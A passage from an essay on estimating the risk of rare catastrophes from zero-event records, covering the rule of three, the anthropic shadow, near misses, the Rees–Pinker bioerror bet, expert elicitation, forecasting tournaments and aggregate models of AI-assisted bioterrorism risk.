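| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |
| 10% | 0.02% | more than 99.99% |

Eighty years without a nuclear war are strong evidence against a yearly chance of 10%. They are very weak evidence for a yearly chance of 0.01% over one of 1%, because such a record is only 2.2 times as likely at the lower figure. Someone who began by thinking those two figures equally likely should now give the lower one a 69% chance of being right. The higher one still implies that a nuclear war in the next century is more likely than not.

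The probability that the risk is below 3.7% depends on what one believed before looking at the record, so it need not be 95%. If every value of *p* from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, the average estimate after 80 years without the disaster is 1/82, or 1.2%. Another standard starting point that statisticians also consider neutral gives 0.6%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore recommends starting from everything one already knows about the event, and warns that using the upper bound out of caution can backfire in later calculations.

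The rule can backfire when risks are added together. Suppose ten kinds of catastrophe have each failed to happen for 80 years. Their ten upper bounds add up to 37% a year. But since none of the ten happened in those 80 years, the upper bound on the chance of any of them happening is still 3.7% a year. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes this compounding of pessimism, and adds that the rule can make comparisons between options incoherent. This matters for universal access, which usually involves comparing a new arrangement with an old one. Five years without a catastrophe give a bound of 45% a year, so a new arrangement would look twelve times as dangerous as one with an 80-year record even if both were perfectly safe.

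### When more people get access

The rule treats 80 years as 80 repetitions of the same trial, but only the United States had nuclear weapons in 1946, nine states had them in 2025, and the risk was surely higher during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than thirty years later. The 3.7% is a bound on the average annual risk for the whole period, and it applies to next year only if next year resembles that average.

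Universal access would change the conditions that produced the record. Suppose 100,000 licensed people have used a technology for 20 years without a disaster. That is 2 million person-years, so the upper bound is 1.5 disasters per million person-years. At that rate, the licensed users would have at most about one disaster every seven years, but 5 billion users who behave the same way could have up to 7,500 a year. The record is consistent with both that outcome and complete safety.

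Waiting for a better record is hardly practical. Lowering the bound to one disaster a century using the record alone would take 300 years of universal access without a disaster.

If the technology's power changes, the old record can become even less useful, because a year counts as a trial only if somebody could have caused the disaster that year. Car attacks are similarly weak evidence about people who want everybody to die, because nobody could kill everybody with a car.

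### The anthropic shadow

The rule also assumes that people would be around to record the disaster if it happened. Nobody can look back on a past in which humanity died out, however likely that outcome was. This is an observation selection effect, meaning that the conditions for observing something restrict what one can observe. Tegmark and Bostrom found that the safety case for the Brookhaven collider had overlooked this effect.

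Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that estimates based on the historical record systematically understate how often such catastrophes happen. They have in mind asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. A simple version of the argument, which appeared earlier in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), uses the probability *P* that a catastrophe happens in some period and the probability *Q* that the line leading to human observers survives it. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that survivors have a catastrophe in their past is

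*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, catastrophe strikes 500 of 1,000 planets, and observers survive on 50 of those and on all 500 that escaped. Only 50 of the 550 planets with observers, or 9%, have had a catastrophe, although the true frequency is 50%. The survivors would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows as *Q* shrinks, and if *Q* is zero, every survivor sees a record with no catastrophes.

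Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that we could never discover in our past an event that permanently wiped out life on Earth. But he denies that this biases our estimates, and says the shadow argument leaves out a base rate. Adding a second kind of planet to the example shows how this omission can happen.

| | Safe planets (*P* = 1%) | Dangerous planets (*P* = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
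| All planets | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Observers alive, no catastrophe in their past | 990 | 500 |
| Observers alive, catastrophe in their past | 1 | 50 |
| No observers left | 9 | 450 |

Observers see a clean record on 99.9% of the inhabited safe planets and on 91% of the inhabited dangerous ones, but far fewer of the dangerous planets still have inhabitants. A clean record therefore gives more information than it would seem to from these percentages alone. Of the 1,490 planets where somebody is looking at a clean record, 990 are safe, so an observer there should put the chance of being on a safe planet at 66%. An outsider who could see all 2,000 planets and picked one without a catastrophe would arrive at the same 66%, so the ordinary calculation needs no correction.

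*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also concludes that the naive method is probably fine. Its author sees a high chance of having missed something, because so many clever people accept the shadow argument.

People mostly agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether one's own existence counts as evidence. A defender of the anthropic shadow can say that nobody could ever have found themselves on a dead planet, so the dead planets should be left out of the calculation. But if a man who doesn't know whether a revolver is loaded puts it to his head, pulls the trigger a hundred times, spinning the cylinder each time, and survives, he should conclude that the gun is almost certainly empty. This is so even though he couldn't have observed his own death. I find this argument persuasive for nuclear war, since people were already alive when the risk began in 1945.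 It is less clearly right for asteroids that struck before anyone had evolved.

Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* avoids the problem by using the ages of planets. If cosmic catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. This gives an upper limit of about one such catastrophe per billion years. The limit covers only natural events, so it can't be used to estimate the risk from inventions.

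The dispute matters a great deal for disasters that leave no observers. If the shadow argument is right, 80 years without a disaster put no limit on the yearly chance of extinction, but if Thomas is right, the 3.7% bound applies to extinction too. For a disaster that kills 15% of humanity, which is Bostrom's threshold for devastation, *Q* is practically 1, so the formula gives *P*. People arguing about destroyed cities or a million deaths can therefore ignore the shadow.

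### Near misses

Near misses are more common than the disaster, and they leave witnesses even when the disaster would not. To work out the disaster's rate from them, one lists the steps that lead to it and estimates how often each step leads to the next.

Consider a nuclear war that starts with a false alarm. Suppose, using invented figures, that there were 100 false alarms in 80 years. Duty officers passed ten of them on to commanders, and commanders passed one on to the country's leader, who didn't launch. If *L* is the chance that a leader who receives such an alarm launches, then

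wars a year = 100/80 × 10/100 × 1/10 × *L* = 0.0125 × *L*

If *L* is 10%, the chance of war is about 0.13% a year, and if *L* is 50%, it is 0.6%. Even if leaders always launched, it would be 1.25%, a third of the bound from the rule of three. This improves on that bound, but it covers only one route to war and relies on a single alarm that reached a leader. The last step is always the hardest to estimate because nobody has ever seen it fail.

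People disagree about how many near misses there have been, but some of that disagreement doesn't affect the estimate. Adding 900 trivial alarms to a list of 100 would cut the share that officers passed on from 10% to 1%, but the number passed on would still be 10. (The estimate would change if one multiplied the number of alarms by a fixed chance of war.) How far each alarm got matters more, because a second alarm that reached a leader would double the estimate.

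Stanislav Petrov's false alarm in 1983 is hard to interpret. It may have been a check working as intended, or one man's decision may have prevented a war, depending on what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. The public didn't hear about the incident until the 1990s, so other cases may still be secret.

Assuming that the checks fail independently causes more trouble. If nobody has records of whole chains, an analyst may have to estimate each check's miss rate separately, perhaps from drills, and multiply the rates. Three checks that each miss 10% of false alarms would together miss one in 1,000 if they were independent. But suppose 90 of the 100 alarms come in calm times, when each check misses 5%, and ten come during a crisis, when everyone expects an attack and each check misses 55%. Each check still misses 10% on average, but about 17 in 1,000 alarms get past all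 three. With 100 alarms in 80 years, the yearly chance of war is then 2.1%, rather than the 0.13% calculated by assuming independence.

Laboratories have near misses too. Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, mentions the foot-and-mouth virus that leaked from the Pirbright site in Surrey in 2007 and caused a serious outbreak. Containment failed completely, but foot-and-mouth is a disease of livestock that hardly ever infects people. How much this leak raises the estimated chance of a laboratory leak causing a human pandemic depends on how similar Pirbright's precautions were to those in laboratories that keep human viruses.

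### The bet between Rees and Pinker

Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, had been warning about such accidents since 2002. On the website Long Bets he predicted that a single case of bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months, and that those six months would begin before the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. Casualties included people who needed hospital treatment as well as the dead, but ideally not indirect deaths. In 2017 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against him, with the winnings going to charity.

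Their reasons match the two ways of reading a record that contains no disaster. Pinker argued that an extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened before is unlikely, and that few people want senseless destruction. Rees expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe, which would make the old record a poor guide.

Covid-19 then caused well over a million casualties, but the bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. Ostertag (2020) was already asking that April, in *All We Have Is Each Other*, whether the pandemic resulted from a bioerror or from growing human populations and shrinking animal habitats.

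When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts thought that the virus had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. But he and Rees agreed at once to wait, because they couldn't rule out that an altered virus had leaked from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. By June they wrote that the bet might never be settled.

According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men who favours the lab-leak explanation, Rees and Pinker agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of 11 listed public health agencies had said that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. The rule came from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus by a user called Tamay. Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, explains that their original terms were too vague to settle the bet because neither man had expected the cause of the event to be so unclear.

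Ridley objects that these agencies were never going to answer. The American agency had taken no position, most of the others had said nothing either way, and Public Health England no longer existed. Under the rule, their silence had the same effect as a finding that the virus was natural.

In December 2024 a Republican-controlled committee of the US House of Representatives endorsed the theory that COVID came from a lab leak, though Fortune (2024) noted that government agencies and scientists still had not reached a consensus. *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab* (Klepper, 2025) reported in late January that the CIA had come to the same view with low confidence. That was a few weeks after the deadline, and the CIA isn't a public health agency anyway.

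The Metaculus question resolved as "No" in early January 2025, so Pinker won under the agreed rule. There seems to be no public record that Long Bets has closed the bet or paid the charity. Shortly before the deadline, Pinker told Ridley that he would probably win but put the chance of a lab leak at 0.6. Rees also thought the odds had moved towards a laboratory origin. Pinker wrote that winning "does not resolve the scientific question".

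Nobody knows whether Covid-19 was man-made, so any estimate of the risk is uncertain. Suppose someone estimates the yearly chance of a man-made pandemic from the 45 years after 1975, when biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on limits for recombinant DNA research. If there were no such pandemics in that time, the 95% upper bound is 6.4% a year. If Covid-19 was the only one, the upper bound is about 10%, and the simplest estimate rises from zero to 2.2%.

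## Asking experts and weighing their answers

Rees and Pinker had both followed the subject for years, yet neither could say afterwards whether the event they had bet on had happened. A government deciding about a new technology often has no record to consult, so it asks experts. Their answers add information when they draw on cases or mechanisms that nobody has written down. A virologist who has watched dozens of students try to grow a virus has a good idea of how often beginners fail, even if nobody has counted. But she may know no more than her neighbours about how many people would want to release it.

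### Putting the question

Hardly anyone is an expert on universal access as a whole, so it makes sense to divide the question using the four-factor formula. Virologists can estimate how often attempts would work, people who study terrorism can estimate how many there would be, and public health officials can estimate how many the defences would stop. Generalist forecasters can then estimate the overall risk. If the panels answer separately, nobody copies the most famous expert, and disagreements stay visible. Experts can also review a finished model, as they did for *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*.

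Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, recommend defining every term that two experts could read differently and asking people only about what they know. They suggest breaking a broad question into parts, then letting the expert revise the first answer. They also recommend asking for a best estimate first, then a low and a high one, and always asking experts to explain their reasoning.

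The question "How dangerous is cheap DNA synthesis?" fails this test. A better question is "If anyone may buy a DNA synthesizer without a licence from 2028, what is the chance that somebody deliberately causes an outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people before 2038?" The expert should then answer the same question for a world where buyers need a licence.

Conditional questions like these contain a trap. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be dangerous or nearly harmless, and that release doubles the risk of catastrophe either way, from 5% to 10% if it is dangerous and from 0.1% to 0.2% if it isn't. Suppose also that governments look into the matter first, and allow release in 10% of the dangerous cases and 90% of the harmless ones. Then

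risk if released = 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.2% ≈ 1.2%

risk if not released = 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 0.1% ≈ 4.5%

These two figures are correct answers, but they make release look almost four times safer when it actually doubles the risk. The question should therefore specify that the release happens for an unrelated reason, such as a court ruling on a technicality.

The estimated risk also depends on how the experts' answers are combined. If five experts say 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 30%, the median is 1% and the mean is 6.9%. One alarmed expert can't easily move the median. The mean is the right figure for someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, or who plans to multiply the probability by a loss. Since the two figures differ by a factor of about seven, a report should give both, along with the individual answers.

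### Old warnings and what happened

Several experts have made forecasts about nuclear and biological weapons that can now be checked. Nielsen quotes Admiral Leahy's. President Kennedy made his at a press conference in March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons. The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison published his in the 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism*. Lugar (2005), then chairman of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists and published the answers from 85 of them in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*. The last forecast is from a commission set up by Congress and led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, which reported in December 2008.

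| Forecast | Wording | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Leahy, 1945 | "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives" | The first test succeeded in July 1945 |
| Kennedy, 1963 | "by 1970, unless we are successful, there may be 10 nuclear powers", and "15 or 20" by 1975 | Probably six in 1970 and seven in 1975 |
| Allison, 2004 | "on the current path", a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the next decade is "more likely than not" | No attack |
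| Lugar's survey, 2005 | Average 29.2% and median 20% for a nuclear attack anywhere in ten years | No attack |
| Lugar's survey, 2005 | Median of six new nuclear states in 20 years | One at most, North Korea |
| US commission, 2008 | "more likely than not" that terrorists somewhere use a weapon of mass destruction by the end of 2013, unless the world acts "decisively and with great urgency" | No attack with mass casualties |

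Even with hindsight, the commission's forecast is hard to score. In April 2013 a man in Mississippi posted letters containing ricin, a poison from castor beans, to President Obama and a senator. Nobody was hurt, but ricin is a biological toxin, and the commission didn't say how many victims there had to be. Lugar's questions about biological and chemical attacks had a similar problem. He asked about "major" attacks with "numerous" deaths but, as Booker and colleagues point out, defined neither word.

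### What a failed forecast shows

Leahy's forecast was categorical, so a single explosion refuted it. Lugar's respondents gave a nuclear attack within the decade a 29.2% chance on average, so they thought a decade without one more than twice as likely. A sceptic who put the chance of an attack at 1% would have given the attack-free decade that followed a 99% chance, compared with the respondents' 70.8%, so the outcome favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.4. Someone who began by thinking the two equally credible should now give the sceptic a 58% chance of being the better forecaster. If 30% forecasts are accurate and the events are independent, the chance that none of the events happens falls below 5% only when there are at least nine of them.

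The survey's highest average estimate for the five-year period was 27.1%, for a radioactive "dirty bomb" affecting a large part of a city. Even if the four kinds of attack in the survey were independent, the averages implied a 39% chance that none would happen in five years. Arms Control Wonk (2009) missed this when it remarked, four years after the survey, that 2010 would have to be very gruesome for the five-year estimates to be valid.

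The forecasts of new nuclear states are a much harder test, though few people who quote the survey mention them. Only three of the 63 experts who answered the 20-year question expected fewer than two new states. If new nuclear states appeared independently, the chance of seeing at most one when the true average was six would be 1.7%. That figure somewhat exaggerates the experts' error, because one country's bomb can prompt its neighbour to build one, which makes the number of new states vary more. But it is still evidence that the experts expected too much proliferation, and a single quiet decade can't provide evidence that strong about attacks.

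The highest figure came from the physicist Richard Garwin, who told a congressional hearing that the chance of a nuclear explosion within a year was 20%, or perhaps 10%. Arms Control Wonk (2007), which reported his testimony, objected that 20% a year makes an explosion nearly 90% likely within ten years, and suggested a chance about ten times lower. Nineteen years have passed without the kind of explosion Garwin warned of. The probability of that would have been 1.4% if the chance had stayed at 20% every year, and 14% if it had stayed at 10%. A 14% probability is too high to refute Garwin's lower figure, and his estimate covered only one year.

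### Whether the errors lean one way

Five of the six rows in the table are about harm or the spread of weapons, and in all five the experts expected more than happened. These rows are weaker evidence of a pattern than they may seem, because they aren't independent. Allison answered Lugar's survey and also sat on the 2008 commission, and all three forecasts concern roughly the same decade. The table also favors famous forecasts, such as a president's warning about 20 nuclear states, because nobody keeps a list of the officials who correctly said that nothing much would happen.

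There are still reasons to expect exaggeration. Booker and colleagues cite the philosopher Michael Huemer, who argues that people who worry about threats to national security are the most likely to become experts on them. They also cite the journalist Carl Bialik, who says that a greater threat makes those experts' knowledge more valuable. Lugar also chose people he knew, and he wanted more attention for a cause he had worked on since 1991. Almost four-fifths of the respondents thought their country spent too little on preventing proliferation and none thought it spent too much, so they are unlikely to represent everyone who knows the subject.

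Some of the answers may hardly have been estimates. Booker and colleagues noticed that answers from 50% to 59% were far more common than those just above or below, probably because many respondents wrote 50%. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea, but such an answer raises the average as much as a considered estimate of 50% would.

The answers about nuclear attack ranged from 0% to 100%. Working from the published charts, Booker and colleagues estimated that the kind of weapon and the length of time explained only 8% of the variation. The respondents didn't have to give their reasons, so nobody can find out what explains the rest, such as whether an answer was based on knowledge of uranium thefts or on a film.

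### Whether the warnings worked

A warning can turn out false because it led people to act. Kennedy qualified his with "unless we are successful", and in some ways his successors were. Most countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty after 1968, and several that had looked into building a bomb, such as Sweden, gave up the idea. By 2005, Lugar's own programme had helped to remove all nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan and to destroy 6,624 warheads.

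This defence could be made for any warning, so it needs evidence that the warning, or the worry behind it, changed what people did, and that what they did could have prevented the harm. There is little such evidence for Lugar's survey. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cite it, but none was an official policy document from Congress or the executive branch, and they found little sign that it changed anyone's mind. The programme against loose nuclear material is more likely to have prevented the harm, but it was already 13 years old when the experts answered, so they had presumably allowed for it.

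The commission said its forecast applied only if the world failed to act. In January 2010, it gave the US government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. So by its own account, the urgent action had not taken place a year later, at least in that field, and no mass-casualty attack had occurred by the end of 2013. This counts only mildly against the forecast, since "more likely than not" leaves up to a 50% chance of no attack.

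Forecasters could avoid the problem by giving a separate probability for each policy governments might adopt. Suppose a forecaster says that the chance of an attack is 40% if governments do nothing and 10% if they secure all their plutonium, and that they are equally likely to do either. Her overall forecast is 25%. If governments secure the plutonium and no attack happens, she can claim some credit, because she gave that outcome a 90% chance. If governments do nothing and no attack happens, she can't claim that her warning prevented one.

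### The tournament of 2022

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record on short-term questions) and had them argue in order to get better answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains the reasoning that, with teams and cash prizes, the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill should lead them to converge on good estimates.

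In 2022, AI experts and superforecasters disagreed about the probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2100. The AI experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Members of each group also disagreed with one another, and the middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. Few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. These forecasts are too old to treat as current, but they show that months of discussion need not produce agreement when neither side has evidence that the other accepts.

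The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, that had answers by 2025.

| | Superforecasters | Specialists | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance given to AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | It did, in July 2025 |
| Average chance given to the results on four AI tests, including the Olympiad | 9.7% | 24.6% | These results |
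| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024, million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The AI specialists did better than the superforecasters on AI, where progress was fast, but the climate specialists did worse than them on climate technology, where it was slow. In both fields, the specialists had expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Four rows are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest checking whether people in a field have tended to expect too much of it before trusting its specialists on a new technology.

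Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the specialists answering in their own field were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. Individual forecasters couldn't beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

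The tournament's organizers had hoped to learn whose long-term fears to trust, but they found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and how likely they thought extinction was. The specialists foresaw more of AI's progress, but that doesn't show they are right about what AI will do to people, so the data don't justify accepting their 3% on that basis. The next group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

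### Forecasts about AI and epidemics

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey much closer to the question of universal access, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how that chance would change if AI reached certain capabilities, and if governments and companies took certain precautions.

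| Condition | Median expert's chance for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The experts thought precautions would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds in the influenza scenario. The safeguards on AI included a requirement that the most capable models be proprietary, so that nobody outside the company could download them. Comparing the last two rows is therefore close to comparing wide access with restricted access. But the 0.4% is for all the precautions together, so these medians don't show how much each one contributed. If screening DNA orders accounted for most of the reduction, open-weight models might be nearly as safe with screening as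 closed ones, and if it accounted for little, they might be far more dangerous.

The experts were badly wrong about timing. The median respondent thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also gained a second capability on the list, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

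In a later test, the predictions were wrong in the opposite direction. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, covers 77 people who predicted the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues before they came out.

| Predicted success at all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
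| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, even though they knew the work best. They may have forgotten how hard it was to learn. However, they expected AI to multiply success by only about 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply a factor of two. The trial was too small to rule out either factor, but it showed that nearly everyone overestimated how many beginners would finish. There were also few forecasters, so the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

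The two surveys fit together if experts underestimated how soon AI would pass written tests but overestimated how much a model that passes them would help a beginner in the lab. Someone who checked only one survey would conclude that experts are too complacent, if it was the first, or alarmist, if it was the second.

The surveys also show that people may not stick to their conditional forecasts. The median expert in the first survey said the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, which it later did. Yet when Parry and colleagues asked a different panel some months later, the median forecast for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage as well as those that killed 100,000 people. The second panel may never have thought the test important, or people may overestimate how much a future result will alarm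 them.

Learning the trial's results changed the forecasters' estimates modestly. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together. In the initial survey, the middle half of estimates had ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. They said they would put the risk at about 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of AI users succeeded, against 5% of people with only the internet. Unlike Lugar's respondents, these forecasters had been told how wrong most of them had been.

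### Whether a track record can expose exaggerated fears

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, for tail risks, we can't set the reasons aside and trust whoever has been right most often. Their point depends on how people score forecasts. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster receives the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so the best possible score is zero. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it one in a million. If it doesn't happen, the first scores −0.01 and the second almost exactly zero, even though the first may have exaggerated the risk ten thousand times over. If it does happen, the first scores −4.6 and the second −13.8. A forecaster who had said zero, as Leahy in effect did, would score minus infinity, and no later forecasts could make up for it.

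Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them all. F always reports the true probability, and G does too, except that G never reports less than 1%. F is therefore the better forecaster, and they ask how many forecasts it would take for F to score higher than G with 95% probability.

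Let *ε* be G's lowest forecast, here 0.01. F and G differ only on the fraction *ε* of events whose true probability is below *ε*, and F's average advantage on those events is also proportional to *ε*. Over all events, F's advantage is therefore proportional to *ε*², or about one in 10,000. Luck moves individual scores by far more than that, with a variance of about 0.1. Averaging over *n* forecasts divides this variance by *n*, so F's advantage stands out only when *n* is on the order of 1/*ε*⁴, or a hundred million forecasts. For the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, they calculate that it would take a trillion. They conclude that nobody could detect such exaggeration from a track record.

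The arithmetic is right for forecasters who answer different questions. If F and G answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels, because they give the same forecast and get the same score on 99% of them. By the same calculation, the number of questions needed is then roughly 100,000 under either score, or about 1,100 if a tester drops those on which they agree. Gross exaggeration takes even fewer questions to detect. By the rule of three, someone who gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, none of which happens, is probably too pessimistic, and certainly so if the true chances were one in a million.

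So a patient tester could detect a general habit of exaggerating rare events. But the 300 events would have to be things like bridge collapses and sudden coups, and a person could judge the odds of those perfectly and still be wrong about AI or engineered pathogens. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument when they say that a good record of forecasting elections isn't evidence that someone can forecast alien landings. This is the stronger of their two objections, because asking more questions wouldn't resolve it.

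They also suspect that the scoring encourages forecasters to report the high end of what they believe, because it penalizes underestimates much more than overestimates. This is only partly a distortion. If someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.001%, their best report under the logarithmic score is the average, about 0.5%. That is close to the high end, but it is also the correct probability given their beliefs, which imply that such an event would happen in about one of every 200 cases.

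Defenders of forecasting reply that a number is useful even if nobody can score it, because others can check it against the forecaster's other beliefs. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, the chance of a certain warning sign at 1%, and the chance of catastrophe if that sign appears at one in a thousand. These estimates can't all be right, because the warning sign alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times his total. If he had only called the risk "negligible" and the warning sign "unlikely", nobody would have noticed the inconsistency.

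The same check works on the institute's survey. Anyone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if AI matches the virologists in time, can't think AI is more than 20% likely to do so, because 0.2 × 1.5% is already 0.3%. That is consistent with expecting AI to match them after 2030. Once AI had matched them, the forecaster had to accept 1.5% or say which of the earlier numbers was wrong, and either answer would be useful to a government. In *Framing the Questions*, Scouras similarly thinks that studying the risk of nuclear war could be useful for policy even if it never produces a precise figure.

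Checking a set of beliefs for consistency can reveal errors, but consistent beliefs can still be wrong. Lugar's respondents were quite consistent. Their average estimate of the risk over five years was 16.4%, which implies 30% over ten years if the risk stays constant, and their average for ten years was 29.2%. Correcting an estimate also requires readers to check how it was produced. Lugar had warned that his survey was not a scientific poll, yet Booker and colleagues found that 105 of the 119 documents citing it used or repeated its results without serious criticism. Only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied.

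## Combining the findings and deciding under the doubt that remains

Anyone deciding on access needs one estimate that combines the counts of past attacks, the laboratory trials and the forecasts. Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, made one for bioterrorism in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. He considered only "lone wolf" attacks, in which one person or a very small group makes a virus to start an epidemic, and asked how many more people would die if AI could teach amateurs to do this.

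### Righetti's bioterrorism model

The model multiplies six factors. Righetti estimated four of them separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else. He left out people who couldn't afford the equipment.

| Factor, without help from AI | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Others | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
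| People who could afford it | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | American degree and wealth statistics, scaled up to the world |
| Chance of making a virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% | expert estimates, a survey, error rates in other skilled work |
| Chance of overcoming practical obstacles, such as the police | 65% | 26% | 26% | records of terrorist plots, assassination attempts and heists |
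| Attempts per million capable people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | past plots, other violent crimes, a survey |
| Chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people | 20% | 20% | 20% | largely private conversations with experts |
| Average deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | natural epidemics |

The head counts are the most reliable figures. Estimating an attacker's chance of making a virus took more guesswork, because it depends on how long the attacker keeps trying. Righetti studied the planning of past attacks, compared the pattern with how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships, and concluded that 32% of attackers who spend a month trying would last three months and 8% would last a year. The chance of success after each length of time came from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey.

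The attempt rate is the weakest figure. Past plots suggested about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year, and assassination attempts on American presidents suggested about 0.1 per million people. The survey's answers for people with biology doctorates ranged from 1 to 100 per million. Righetti thought some of these were unreasonably high and settled on 0.3 per million, about a third of the rate at which airline pilots seem to crash their aircraft deliberately.

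With these middle values, 150,000 × 20% × 65% gives 19,500 biologists who could carry out an attack. At 0.3 attempts per million, they would make 0.0059 attacks a year. The graduates add 0.0016 and everyone else 0.0003, for a total of about 0.0077. One release in five becomes an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.15%.

Righetti then supposed that AI enabled an additional 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus within three months and helped attackers with planning. He raised the laboratory success rates to 40%, 11% and 1%. He also doubled the attempt rate for everyone without a biology doctorate, because an easier attack might tempt more people. The table gives his results and those of his reviewers, with 90% ranges in brackets.

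| | Righetti, without AI's help | Righetti, with it | Reviewers, without it | Reviewers, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

These figures depend on nobody adding safeguards and on an effect that did not appear in the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models but may exist in later ones.

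Without the assumed doubling of the attempt rate, the middle values give a yearly chance of about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. That assumption therefore accounts for nearly half of the risk that AI adds, and no uplift trial can check it.

The 14,000 deaths are the median of Righetti's simulations, but a comparison with benefits requires the average, which is much higher. If the results roughly follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), as many of his inputs do, the average is about 58,000 with AI's help and 8,000 without it. AI then adds about 50,000 deaths a year rather than 12,000.

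Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their medians were close to Righetti's, but some reviewers' 90% ranges didn't overlap. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the reviewers had read his draft and were filling in his model. Righetti acknowledges this and points to the larger survey, whose respondents hadn't seen his estimates, but he thought that survey's attempt rates were too high.

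### Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths a year

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research gave a higher estimate in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* (2025). He estimated that releasing open-weight models that substantially help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 more people a year on average than if nobody released such models and companies guarded their closed ones well.

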